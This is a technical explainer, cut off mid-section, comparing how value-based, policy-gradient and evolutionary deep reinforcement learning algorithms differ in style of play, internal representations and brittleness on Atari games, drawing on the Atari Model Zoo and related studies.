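# Whether different deep reinforcement learning algorithms develop distinct styles of play and internal representations

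## The three families of algorithm and what a score leaves out

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error from a numerical reward. Deep RL combines this with neural networks, functions with thousands to billions of adjustable weights. Researchers have used it to train agents that play video games from the screen image, make simulated robots walk and solve reasoning problems in text. Several quite different algorithms can train these agents, and researchers mostly rank the algorithms by the average score their agents reach on a shared set of tasks.

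Two agents with the same average score may differ in how they play, how they process what they see, and under what conditions they fail. If those differences come from the choice of algorithm, a table of scores is a poor guide to which agent to use. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) notes that researchers had put much less effort into understanding what the algorithms learn than into raising their scores.

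### Agents, rewards and Markov decision processes

An *agent* is the program that makes the decisions, and its *environment* is everything it acts on. At each time step the agent receives a *state* $s$ (in a video game, roughly what is on the screen) and takes an *action* $a$ (a joystick move). It then receives a *reward* $r$, a number such as the points just scored, and the next state $s'$. The agent chooses actions using its *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep RL, a neural network with weights $\theta$ computes either the policy or something the policy can be derived from.

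*A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard formal description of such a problem, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a distribution over starting states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The *return* is the sum of the discounted rewards in one episode, $R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_{t+1}$, and the aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

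Three other quantities appear throughout the field. The state value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and then follows its policy. Their difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is the *advantage*. An advantage of +2 means that taking the action first earns two more points on average than following the policy from the start.

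*Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ivanov, 2019) explains that a policy and an MDP together determine the probability of every possible sequence of states and actions. The expected return is a single number computed from that distribution, and many different distributions can give the same number.

### The Atari benchmark

Much of the evidence comparing the algorithms comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, a software interface to games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The games differ widely in look and difficulty, but in every one the agent receives a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, chooses a joystick action, and gets the change in the game score as its reward. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one network design on seven games with identical settings. It beat all earlier methods on six of them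 and an expert human player on three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still introduces deep Q-learning through this benchmark.

Mnih and colleagues shrank the image to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gave the network the last four frames together so that motion was visible. They also clipped the rewards during training, counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, whatever its size in points. This let them use one learning rate for all games, but it meant the agent could not distinguish large rewards from small ones.

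### Value-based methods: DQN

The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues learns action values. It relies on a consistency condition: the value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. For each recorded step the algorithm computes a target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$. Here $a'$ ranges over the actions possible in the next state, and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights, which later versions of DQN refresh only at intervals so that the target does not shift with every update. The network has one output per action. To act, the agent takes the action with the highest output, except that during training it takes a random one with probability $\epsilon$. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to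 0.1 over the first million frames.

The algorithm trains on random batches drawn from a replay buffer. Mnih and colleagues used batches of 32 steps and a buffer holding the last million frames. They gave an example of what goes wrong without a buffer. If the network currently rates "move left" highest, the agent sees mostly the left side of the screen and learns mostly about it, and if that preference flips, the data shift with it. This feedback can trap the weights in a poor solution or make them diverge. A buffer reduces the feedback by averaging the training data over many past versions of the policy.

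Q-learning can learn from a buffer because it is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. Its target uses the best next action, whichever action the agent actually took. An *on-policy* method learns only from data that the current policy produced. Majid, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies*, attribute off-policy methods' lower data requirements to their repeated use of old data.

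### Policy-gradient methods: A2C and PPO

A policy-gradient method has the network output action probabilities and changes them directly. The usual estimate of the direction in which to move the weights is

$$g \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where the sum runs over a batch of $N$ time steps, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change of weights that would make the chosen action more likely, and $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of that action's advantage. Actions that turned out better than expected become more probable, and those that turned out worse become less so.

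In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) used a network with two outputs, an *actor* that gives the policy and a *critic* that estimates $V(s)$. The two shared all layers except the last. The critic provided the baseline for the advantage, which was estimated by adding the rewards of the next few steps to the critic's value for the state reached, then subtracting its value for the starting state. The objective also included a bonus for the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. This bonus kept the policy from settling on one action too early. Their algorithm, A3C, ran many copies of the agent in parallel without synchronising them; A2C is the synchronous version.

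Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, limits how far one update can move the policy. It maximises

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

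where $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one and $\epsilon$ is now the clipping range, typically 0.2. If a good action had probability 0.5 when the agent took it, the objective stops rewarding any increase beyond 0.6. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, this version averaged 0.82. The same method without any limit averaged −0.39.

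*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes PPO as one of the most popular on-policy algorithms, and language-model developers use both PPO and its relative GRPO. In each round, PPO collects fresh *rollouts*, which are stretches of play by the current policy, and trains on them several times.

In most comparisons, value-based algorithms learn from a replay buffer and policy-gradient algorithms learn from fresh data, but these pairings are not necessary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes ACER, an actor-critic agent that learns from a replay buffer. Mnih, Badia and colleagues trained Q-learning without a buffer by running many agents in parallel, so that the data at any moment were varied enough. A difference between DQN and A2C could therefore come from the source of the data and have little to do with whether the network learns values or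 probabilities.

### Evolutionary methods: ES and the genetic algorithm

Evolution strategies (ES), in the form that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied to Atari, never look inside an episode. The algorithm makes $n$ copies of the network, adds random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to the weights of each, lets each copy play an episode, and records its total return $F_i$. Then it updates

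$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. The weights move towards the perturbations that scored well, in proportion to how well they scored. The method has no value function and no discounting, and it does not record which action earned which point. In effect it climbs a blurred version of the return, averaged over nearby weights.

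The genetic algorithm (GA) of Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, is simpler still. From a population of about 1,000 networks it keeps the $T$ best scorers as parents. Each child is a copy of a randomly chosen parent plus noise,

$$\theta' = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$$

so every weight gets its own independent draw from a normal distribution. One network, the *elite*, passes unchanged into the next generation; to find it, the algorithm replays the top ten for 30 more episodes each and takes the best average. Such and colleagues deliberately left out refinements such as mixing the weights of two parents. They class ES with the gradient methods, because its weighted sum approximates a gradient, and call only the GA gradient-free. Both work by perturbing weights and scoring whole episodes, which is what sets them apart from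 DQN and PPO.

### Why the rules might produce different agents

The rules require the network to compute different things. In Pong, while the ball is far away, no single move matters much. DQN must still output the right expected score for every action, so its hidden layers need some information about how the game is going. A network that outputs only action probabilities doesn't need this information. A2C's critic does, and where the actor and critic share layers, the actor's layers carry it too. ES and the GA favor any weights that produce good actions, whether or not the network predicts anything. This suggests that evolved networks would have the least orderly representations, but the argument rests only on the form of the rules and needs checking against trained networks.

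DQN and A2C also differ in how risk affects what they learn. DQN's target uses the value of the best next action, so its estimate for a position next to a hazard leaves out the risk from the random steps the agent takes one time in ten. A2C learns from returns that include the agent's own mistakes, which lower the value of such positions. All else equal, on-policy training should keep an agent further from hazards while it still acts partly at random.

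The methods also differ in where they add randomness. DQN and the policy-gradient methods vary single actions, so a deviation may last only one step. ES and the GA vary the network's weights, which changes how it plays for the whole episode. Salimans and colleagues reported that ES taught a simulated humanoid to walk sideways or backwards. They never saw these gaits with TRPO, the policy-gradient method from which PPO was developed, and took this as a sign that ES explores differently.

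### The case against expecting a difference

All these methods seek the policy with the highest expected return. Given enough data, a large enough network and a single best policy, they should all arrive at the same behaviour, regardless of how they learn it.

A mathematical result makes the case much sharper for two of the families. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, considered agents that maximise reward minus a penalty, $\tau$ times the divergence of the policy from some reference policy $\bar\pi$. With a uniform reference this amounts to an entropy bonus of strength $\tau$, the "temperature". The best policy for given action values is then a graded preference in place of a strict choice of the maximum:

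$$\pi(a \mid s) = \bar\pi(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\tau}, \qquad V(s) = \tau \log \mathbb E_{a \sim \bar\pi}\left[e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}\right]$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $Q = V + \tau \log(\pi/\bar\pi)$, so a network that holds the action values already holds a policy and a state value. Schulman and colleagues put this expression into the squared-error loss of Q-learning and differentiated. The expected gradient splits into

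$$\underbrace{-\tau\,\mathbb E\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi\, \Delta_t\right] + \tau^2\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb E\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \bar\pi)\right]}_{\text{policy gradient, times } \tau} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb E\left[\tfrac12 (V - \hat V_t)^2\right]}_{\text{critic's error}}$$

where $\Delta_t$ is an advantage estimate over several steps, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence in the penalty, whose gradient acts only through the policy at the states visited, and $\hat V_t$ is the critic's target, held fixed. This is the update of an actor-critic method. "Soft" Q-learning, as this version is called, is a policy-gradient method in different notation.

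Richemond and Maginnis (2017), in *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q*, reached the same conclusion with a shorter proof based on the duality between entropy and the softmax function. Their argument is rigorous for problems with a single decision but, by their own account, heuristic for problems with more than one. As the temperature goes to zero, soft Q-learning becomes ordinary Q-learning, which uses a hard maximum.

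The gradients are equal only under strict conditions. The agent must act by the graded policy above, and that same policy must have produced the training data. The penalty must count in future rewards as well as in the current step, whereas ordinary A2C applies the bonus only to the current step. The gradients are equal only on average, so estimates from a few samples can differ. The critic's error must also be weighted by $1/\tau$ relative to the policy term. At the usual $\tau = 0.01$ that weight is 100, whereas A2C normally uses 0.5, and Schulman and colleagues found that training with 100 was unstable for both methods.

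They tested this in practice on Atari. Starting from A2C, they replaced only the update rule with the soft Q-learning one, kept the network and parallel rollouts, and rescaled the two parts of the gradient to A2C's usual weights. Over three runs per game, the learning curves were almost identical on most games. This is good evidence that the label "Q-learning" makes little difference by itself. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because the curves show only scores and the two updates were very close by construction after the rescaling.

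DQN breaks nearly all of the theorem's conditions. It takes a hard maximum, acts greedily with occasional random moves, and learns from a buffer of actions taken by older policies. PPO clips its objective and goes over the same data several times. The theorem does not cover ES or the GA. The equivalence therefore rules out a difference between idealised versions of two families, and suggests that a difference between real agents from those families should come from the buffer, the exploration scheme, the network's outputs and the weights on the parts of the loss.

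We also cannot assume that the agents get near a common optimum. Such and colleagues compared their GA with published results for DQN, A3C and ES on 13 Atari games, and included random search over weights as a check. Random search beat DQN on three games, A3C on six and ES on three, which suggests that the trained agents had got stuck well short of the best policy. The four learning algorithms performed about equally well overall, but they did best on different games, with A3C leading on four and each of the others on three. Such and colleagues called the comparison preliminary, and it was loose, since DQN had 200 million frames of play against the GA's billion and A3C's results came from a different set of starting positions. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the methods converge on the same play.

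### Equal returns, different play

Even optimal agents may behave differently. In a simple MDP, for example, the agent chooses between a left room and a right room, collects its reward, and the episode ends. The left room always gives a reward of 6. The right room gives 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, which is also 6 on average, so both choices are optimal.

| Policy | Mean return | Standard deviation | Mean if the right room pays only 30% of the time | Mean if the left room pays 2 |
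|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Always right | 6 | 4.9 | 3 | 6 |
| Left or right at even odds | 6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4 |

All three policies are optimal, so a benchmark would give them the same score, but two of them never visit the same room. A small change to the environment halves the return of one of these two and doesn't affect the other. A different change swaps these effects, so neither is safer in general.

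These policies have the same expected return, so the details of the algorithm determine which one training produces. An entropy bonus with $\tau = 0.01$ makes choosing each room with equal probability the best policy, by $0.01 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.007 points. DQN chooses the room with the higher estimated value, so estimates of 5.9 for one room and 6.1 for the other are enough to produce a fixed habit, and another run might learn the opposite one. The GA scores each network on a single episode before it picks parents. If half of 1,000 networks go right, about 300 of them score 10, and if selection keeps fewer than 300 networks, every parent is one that goes right. The version of ES that Salimans and colleagues used converts returns to ranks before weighting them, which also favours going right, because a network that goes right outscores one that goes left 60% of the time.

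If the rewards are clipped, as Mnih and colleagues clipped them for DQN, the left room gives 1 for certain and the right room gives 0.6 on average, so DQN learns to go left every time. An observer who compared it with the GA, which Such and colleagues trained on the full game score, would see a cautious value-based agent and a reckless evolved one. Part of that contrast would come from the clipping, because a policy-gradient agent trained on clipped rewards would become cautious too. Real comparisons of algorithms very often have this kind of confound, and it is usually harder to spot.

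### Style, representation and brittleness

Even when scores are used only to compare skill, the winner can depend on which part of training they cover. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues ran PPO, ACER and A2C on 49 Atari games. By average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learners, PPO won 30 games and ACER 18. By average reward over the last 100 episodes, which favours good final play, ACER won 28 and PPO 19.

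Any such average leaves out three separate things. *Style of play* means the regularities in which states an agent visits and which actions it takes, apart from its score. Researchers can measure it from recordings of play alone. *Representation* is the pattern of activity in the network's hidden layers for a given input, and measuring it requires access to the network. *Brittleness* is a large loss of performance after a small change to the input, the weights or the environment, and finding it requires an experiment that makes such a change.

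Score, style and representation don't determine one another. Suppose two networks both always go left in the example above, but one has learned to recognise the door of the left room, while the other outputs "left" whatever it sees. (Salimans and colleagues found that on some Atari games, randomly perturbed weights tended to give policies of the second kind, which took one action regardless of the screen.) The two networks have the same style and score but different representations. If the rooms were swapped, the first network would still find the room that always gives 6, while the second would walk into the other room, and would get nothing if that room had stopped giving rewards.

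To attribute a difference in style or representation to the algorithm, researchers need a *matched-score comparison*, which compares agents that perform equally well. Otherwise the difference may come from skill, because a weak player will differ from a strong one in both respects whatever algorithm trained them. Researchers also need several runs of each algorithm, since changing only the random seed can also change an agent's style and representations.

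Standard benchmark tests are especially poor at measuring brittleness. The GA's Atari agents, for example, were tested on the same random starts they had trained on, with up to 30 frames of doing nothing before play begins. Such and colleagues noted that starts sampled from human play would test generalisation, but they had no database of them. An earlier evolutionary method, HyperNEAT, trained repeatedly on exactly the same deterministic game sequences. Its score also counted any points gained by exploiting design flaws in the games, and Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues pointed out that its strategies could do this in several of them.

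## Seven algorithms on 55 Atari games

The Atari Model Zoo is a public collection of trained agents and software for inspecting them. Such and colleagues released it in December 2018 and presented it the following August at IJCAI, a large AI conference. Their study appears to be the first to compare all three families of algorithm on something other than score. Most of the researchers worked at Uber, and Uber's *Creating a Zoo of Atari-Playing Agents* (2019) gives trust as the reason for asking whether algorithms have distinct styles of play. Before deploying an agent, people need to know whether slight changes would make it fail and whether it has found a loophole in the reward.

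### The agents

The zoo has at least 1,155 runs, with three or more for each of seven algorithms on each of 55 games. The algorithms are A2C, DQN, ES, the GA, IMPALA, Rainbow and Ape-X. IMPALA is an actor-critic method that collects experience from many parallel copies of the agent. Rainbow is DQN with several later improvements, and Ape-X is a DQN variant in which hundreds of parallel copies fill one replay buffer.

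All seven algorithms use nearly the same network. It has three convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights called filters over the image, followed by one fully connected layer and an output for each joystick action. Some algorithms need extra parts after the convolutional layers.

| Algorithm | Family | What it learns from | Addition to the shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Policy-gradient | Fresh play from 20 parallel workers | An output for the state value |
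| IMPALA | Policy-gradient | Recent play from 25 parallel actors | An output for the state value |
| DQN | Value-based | Replay buffer | None |
| Rainbow | Value-based | Replay buffer | Many outputs per action, giving a distribution of returns |
| Ape-X | Value-based | Replay buffer filled by 384 actors | Two separate fully connected streams |
| ES | Evolutionary | Episode returns of 5,000 perturbed copies | None |
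| GA | Evolutionary | Episode returns of 1,000 networks, of which 20 become parents | None |

Such and colleagues let each trained network play for 2,500 time steps and stored the screens, the console's memory and the activity of the hidden layers. They also saved copies of the networks from different points in training, including when an agent reached human-level play, if it did. These copies would make it possible to compare agents at the same score. But no such copies exist for DQN and Rainbow, two of the three value-based algorithms, because those agents came from Dopamine, an earlier Google release that offered only the final networks.

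Dopamine's agents also trained under somewhat different rules. *pretrained atari agents*, a later release from the security company Bitdefender's research group, describes two training protocols used by Atari researchers, which differ mainly in how they make the games unpredictable and how they treat the loss of a life. Dopamine adopted a version of the newer one. The GA started each episode with a random number of idle frames and kept playing until it had lost all its lives, while the zoo's IMPALA agents had episodes that ended at the first lost life. An agent whose episode ends when it loses a life has more reason to be careful than one that keeps playing, so some differences in style could come from this rule alone.

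Most of the analyses used only 13 of the games, which Such and colleagues called a representative subset. They took it from their earlier paper on the GA, *Deep Neuroevolution*, where they chose five games because ES does well on them (Frostbite, Gravitar, Kangaroo, Venture and Zaxxon) and four because it does badly (Amidar, Enduro, Skiing and Seaquest). The other four came from the start of the alphabetical list. Because nine of the 13 games were chosen for how well or badly ES does on them, the subset will probably make evolution look more different from the other families than a random set would.

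### Guessing the algorithm from one frame

To measure how distinctive the styles are, Such and colleagues trained an image classifier for each game to predict which algorithm had trained an agent from a single greyscale frame of its play. Each classifier was a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The researchers collected 2,501 frames from each agent and kept 20% for testing.

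They reported the results as F1 scores. For A2C, say, *precision* $P$ is the share of frames labelled "A2C" that really came from A2C, and *recall* $R$ is the share of A2C's frames that got that label. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

which is 1 for a perfect classifier. Random guessing among six or seven equally common algorithms would give about 0.15. The mean over algorithms was 0.96 on five games (Amidar, Asterix, Asteroids, Venture and Zaxxon) and lowest on Atlantis, at 0.73. Averaged over all 13 games it comes to 0.91, and no algorithm fell below 0.5 on any game.

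The test behind these numbers was probably much too easy for them to be strong evidence of style. Such and colleagues describe a test set made of frames and don't say that they held out whole runs. Successive frames of an Atari game are almost identical. If the researchers picked the test frames at random, about 96% of them had at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, since the chance that both neighbours also went to the test set is 0.2 × 0.2. The classifier could then do well by recognising episodes. Even without near-duplicates, it could learn the habits of three individual agents per algorithm and give all three the same label. A fairer test would train the classifier on two runs of each algorithm and test it on the third.

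A classifier that sees the whole frame can also use the score, which most of these games display. In the published Seaquest results collected in *Deep Neuroevolution*, DQN averaged 5,861 points and the GA 798, so late in an episode the score display alone would be enough to tell them apart.

The classifier's mistakes may be more informative than its successes. In Seaquest it most often confused A2C, ES and the GA with one another, and Such and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added up the mistakes over all 13 games. Leaked frames would reduce the number of mistakes but would not obviously produce this grouping. Similar scores might produce it, because three weak players would have similar numbers on the screen.

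Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, ran a test that avoids several of these problems. They studied how an attacker could copy a trained agent by watching it, which is easier if the attacker first works out which algorithm trained it. Their classifier received only a sequence of up to 200 actions, with no images. They trained agents with DQN, PPO, A2C and two other actor-critic methods, ACER and ACKTR, on Pong and on Cart-Pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. For each algorithm and task, they kept 50 agents whose reward was above a fixed threshold, so that the classifier could not identify an algorithm from very weak play.

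On Cart-Pole the classifier named the right algorithm 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. PPO was the easiest to recognise, at 99%, followed by DQN at 95%, and ACER was the hardest at 54%. On Pong accuracy was higher still, and the classifier recognised every DQN sequence. Chen and colleagues also split their data at random, so sequences from the same agent could land on both sides. But they then trained new Cart-Pole agents with altered settings and ran the old classifier on them:

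| Change to the new agents | Mean accuracy | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original test) | 82.4% | 95% | 99% |
| Learning rate 50% higher | 79% | 80% | 98% |
| Learning rate 20% lower | 78.4% | 72% | 91% |
| Twice as many training steps | 80% | 88% | 83% |
| One more hidden layer | 71.6% | 96% | 65% |

The classifier had never seen these agents, yet its accuracy stayed far above chance. This is the best evidence that algorithms produce recognisably different behaviour even when the agents all play reasonably well. The last row also helps address the confound of network depth. By default DQN had one hidden layer and the other algorithms had two, but DQN was just as easy to recognise with two.

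It is less clear that the mark counts as a style. On Pong, Chen and colleagues found that the actions that most influenced the classifier were upward moves for A2C, downward moves for ACKTR, and idle steps for DQN, all near the start of the sequence. The agents could be taking these actions while the ball is far away, when they have no effect on the game. The study also included no evolved agents and only one value-based algorithm, so it can't show whether algorithms differ more between families than within them.

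### The Seaquest trap

The clearest difference in visible behaviour in the zoo was in Seaquest. The player steers a submarine, shoots fish for points while avoiding them, and must surface from time to time to refill the oxygen. Such and colleagues played videos of all the runs side by side. In all three runs each of A2C, ES and the GA, the agents dived to the bottom and shot fish until the oxygen ran out. The DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X agents had learned to surface.

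Diving and shooting is a *local optimum*, a strategy that small changes only make worse. An agent that starts to rise loses the points it would have scored at the bottom and gains nothing unless it reaches the surface, refills its oxygen and returns to shooting. Such and colleagues suggested that "greedy" searches for a policy often end up in local optima, and that learning the value of each action can avoid this.

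Such and colleagues checked the grouping with a map of the states the agents visited. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, which describe the complete state of the game. These bytes mean the same thing whichever agent is playing, whereas the hidden layers of two separately trained networks have no common units to compare. The researchers took the memory states from all available runs, compressed each to 50 numbers, and used t-SNE to place them on a plane so that similar states lie close together. The points from A2C and ES covered largely the same areas, while Ape-X's lay in a separate part of the map.

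The t-SNE map is weaker evidence than it seems. Memory holds the score and remaining lives as well as the submarine's position, so a better player's states will look different partly because it plays better. t-SNE also preserves neighbourhoods far better than long distances, so the width of the gap between two groups means little.

The Seaquest comparison doesn't match agents by score, either. An agent that never surfaces can't score well, so a table of scores would already have shown that something was wrong with the A2C, ES and GA agents. The videos show why their scores were low, and that three quite different algorithms got stuck in the same way.

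On Seaquest, A2C behaved like the evolutionary methods, even though it computes gradients through the network as DQN does and has a critic that estimates values. This counts against a simple division by family. The split could be between learning action values and searching for a policy directly, as Such and colleagues proposed. Replay could explain it just as well, because DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X all learn from a replay buffer, while A2C and the evolutionary methods don't. A rare lucky trip to the surface stays in the buffer and can contribute to many updates, whereas A2C uses it once and discards it. IMPALA might have helped distinguish these explanations, but Such and colleagues don't mention it in their account of the game.

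Another experiment shows that ES need not fall into the trap. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a group that overlapped with the zoo's, had already seen plain ES get stuck there, at a median of 960 points over five runs. They then changed what ES was rewarded for. Their "novelty search" version ignored the score and favoured networks whose play differed from earlier play. It compared the memory states of a new episode, step by step, with those in an archive of past episodes, and defined novelty as the average distance to the nearest few:

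$$N(\theta) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left\lVert b(\pi_\theta) - b(\pi_j) \right\rVert$$

where $b(\pi)$ is the record of memory states and $j$ runs over the $k$ most similar entries in the archive.

With this objective ES learned to surface in all five runs, although its median score rose only to 1,044.5. A version that weighted novelty and score equally also surfaced and reached 2,329.7. A third version started with score alone and gave novelty more weight whenever progress stalled. When Conti and colleagues had it adjust the weight every 50 generations, it stayed in the trap at 960 points. It learned to surface and did as well as the equal mixture when they changed only that interval, to 10 generations.

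Hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training, matter too. Conti and colleagues noted that the ES of Salimans and colleagues hadn't fallen into this trap, and attributed that to different hyperparameters. The zoo's ES used settings similar to those of Conti and colleagues, so its three runs only show how ES behaves under settings already known to get it stuck on Seaquest. With other settings, it could well have learned to surface. The same may be true of A2C. Its close relative A3C has a published score of 2,355 on Seaquest, about what the surfacing version of ES reached, although the score alone doesn't show whether that agent surfaced.

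Learning action values doesn't protect an agent from traps in general. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such and colleagues built a maze in which a small robot earned more reward the shorter its straight-line distance to the goal, so a greedy robot would drive into a dead end. DQN, which learns action values, got stuck in the same dead end as the GA. A2C visited it often early in training but settled in a different part of the maze, and ES did worse than the GA. The task differed slightly between algorithms, since DQN and A2C got a reward at every step and DQN had to choose among 25 fixed combinations of speed and turn.

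Frostbite is an example from Atari itself. The player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo and gets a large reward only for entering it once it is finished. DQN averaged 797 points in published results, while the GA reached a median of 4,536. One network found by random search, without any training, built the igloo in 17 moves, entered it, and did the same on the next level. Its median score over 200 test episodes was 3,170. ES and A3C scored lower than DQN in the published results, with 370 and 191 points, so the low scorers on Frostbite came from all three families.

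### Filters in the first layer

Most of a network's weights are hard to interpret, but those in the first layer are easier because they connect directly to pixels. Each first-layer filter has an 8 by 8 grid of weights for each of the four input frames. Plotting these weights as an image shows the pattern of light and dark that the filter responds to most. Researchers nearly always find filters that respond to edges in networks that classify photographs.

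Such and colleagues found that the filters of the gradient-based agents (A2C, DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X) often had some spatial structure and sometimes resembled edge detectors, though they were never as crisp as those in photograph classifiers. The researchers suggested that Atari screens may be too simple to require crisper filters. The filters of ES and the GA looked less regular, even on games where those agents scored about as well as the others. This is the zoo's best evidence of a difference that skill doesn't explain, although the researchers judged the regularity by eye.

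Such and colleagues also compared the weights each agent attached to the four frames. They averaged the absolute size of the weights for each frame and divided by the value for the current frame. In the gradient-based agents, the weights on older frames were smaller. In ES and the GA, they were about as large as those on the current frame, as they are in a network with random weights. ES shrinks all its weights slightly during training, as some gradient methods do, so the researchers could rule out this shrinkage as the whole explanation.

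Some evidence supports using the size of these weights to measure how much an agent uses the past. Such and colleagues ranked 55 games by how strongly DQN's filters weighted the older frames. They compared this ranking with that of Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, who had used information theory to identify eight games where DQN relies on memory. Three of the top four games in the new ranking were among those eight, as were six of the top twelve, counting only games that both studies covered. Such and colleagues checked this only for DQN.

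Uber concluded that evolution may be learning "fundamentally different kinds of representations". A duller explanation is available, at least for the GA. Its final network is a random starting network plus one random mutation for every generation of its ancestry, and the mutations treat all weights alike. If selection had no effect on a particular weight, the accumulated noise in it after $g$ generations would have standard deviation

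$$\sigma\sqrt{g}$$

With the zoo's $\sigma$ of 0.002 and the GA's 348 to 1,834 generations in *Deep Neuroevolution*, this comes to between 0.04 and 0.09. That noise is equally large for old and new frames and has no spatial pattern. The GA's filters would therefore look irregular and evenly spread over time unless selection strongly counteracted the noise, and selection depends only on an episode's total score. ES has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it estimates its update from random perturbations that are also equally large for every weight.

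So the irregular filters may reflect noise in the training method and reveal little about how the agent sees the game. A network can play well with filters that training has not shaped. On Skiing and Venture, the GA beat DQN's final score in its first generation, before any selection among its random networks. DQN and A2C often fail to learn Venture, and Such and colleagues found that their filters then look more random too. The difference in filters between the families largely disappears on that game, even though the GA plays it better.

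Testing whether evolved agents use older frames more would require blanking out those frames and measuring the effect on play. Such and colleagues didn't report doing this. Large weights on an old frame may not affect play if later layers don't use the result.

### A neuron that follows the submarine

Deeper in the network, Such and colleagues looked for single neurons with a recognisable function. They made videos of an Ape-X agent playing Seaquest with all its neurons displayed beside the game, and noticed one in the third convolutional layer whose brightest spot moved with the submarine. To check this, they used a program to collect the image patches that excited the neuron most, and these contained the submarine. They also used the visualisation library Lucid to generate an artificial image that excited the neuron as strongly as possible. The image was tiled with blobs that looked like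 submarines, and the neuron responded strongly all over it.

They found no such neuron in the ES or GA agents, whose activity seemed to be spread over more neurons. This fits the expectation that evolved networks have less orderly representations. But the comparison relies on people not noticing such a neuron while watching videos, which is much weaker evidence than the checks they ran on the Ape-X neuron. The difference could also come from strategy, since an agent that sits on the seabed and shoots has less use for its own exact position than one that has to travel to the surface and back. A2C would help separate the two explanations because it trains by gradient but stays at the bottom, but Such and colleagues don't report whether they found a submarine neuron in it.

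In a map of the activity in A2C's hidden layers, one cluster of frames corresponded to running out of oxygen. The network's activity was different in those frames, although the agent never learned to respond to low oxygen. In Ape-X's map, one cluster corresponded to the repeated moves that take the submarine up to refill. The A2C cluster shows that an agent's behaviour doesn't always reveal the information in its network. It doesn't prove that A2C had learned what the oxygen meter means, because frames with low oxygen also look alike on the screen.

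Networks within one family differed as well. When Such and colleagues generated images to excite the output neurons for Seaquest, the image for Rainbow contained recognisable features such as the submarine's location and the seabed, while the images for DQN were not interpretable. This may be because Rainbow's outputs give the probabilities of different returns, while DQN's give a single expected return for each action. This matters for comparisons between families, because the form of the output can change what a network appears to represent even when both networks learn action values from a replay buffer. In Pong, though, Rainbow and DQN had similar-looking features in the third layer.

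### Noise in the image and in the weights

To test brittleness, Such and colleagues added random noise to the images the agents received, increased it in steps, and recorded how far the scores fell. They used the 13 games, with three runs per algorithm, and reported the results on two scales. Both scales set random play at 0, but the first sets 1 at the agent's own score without noise, and the second sets 1 at the best score of any algorithm on that game. They dropped three games from the first scale because at least one algorithm had played worse than random on each of them even without noise.

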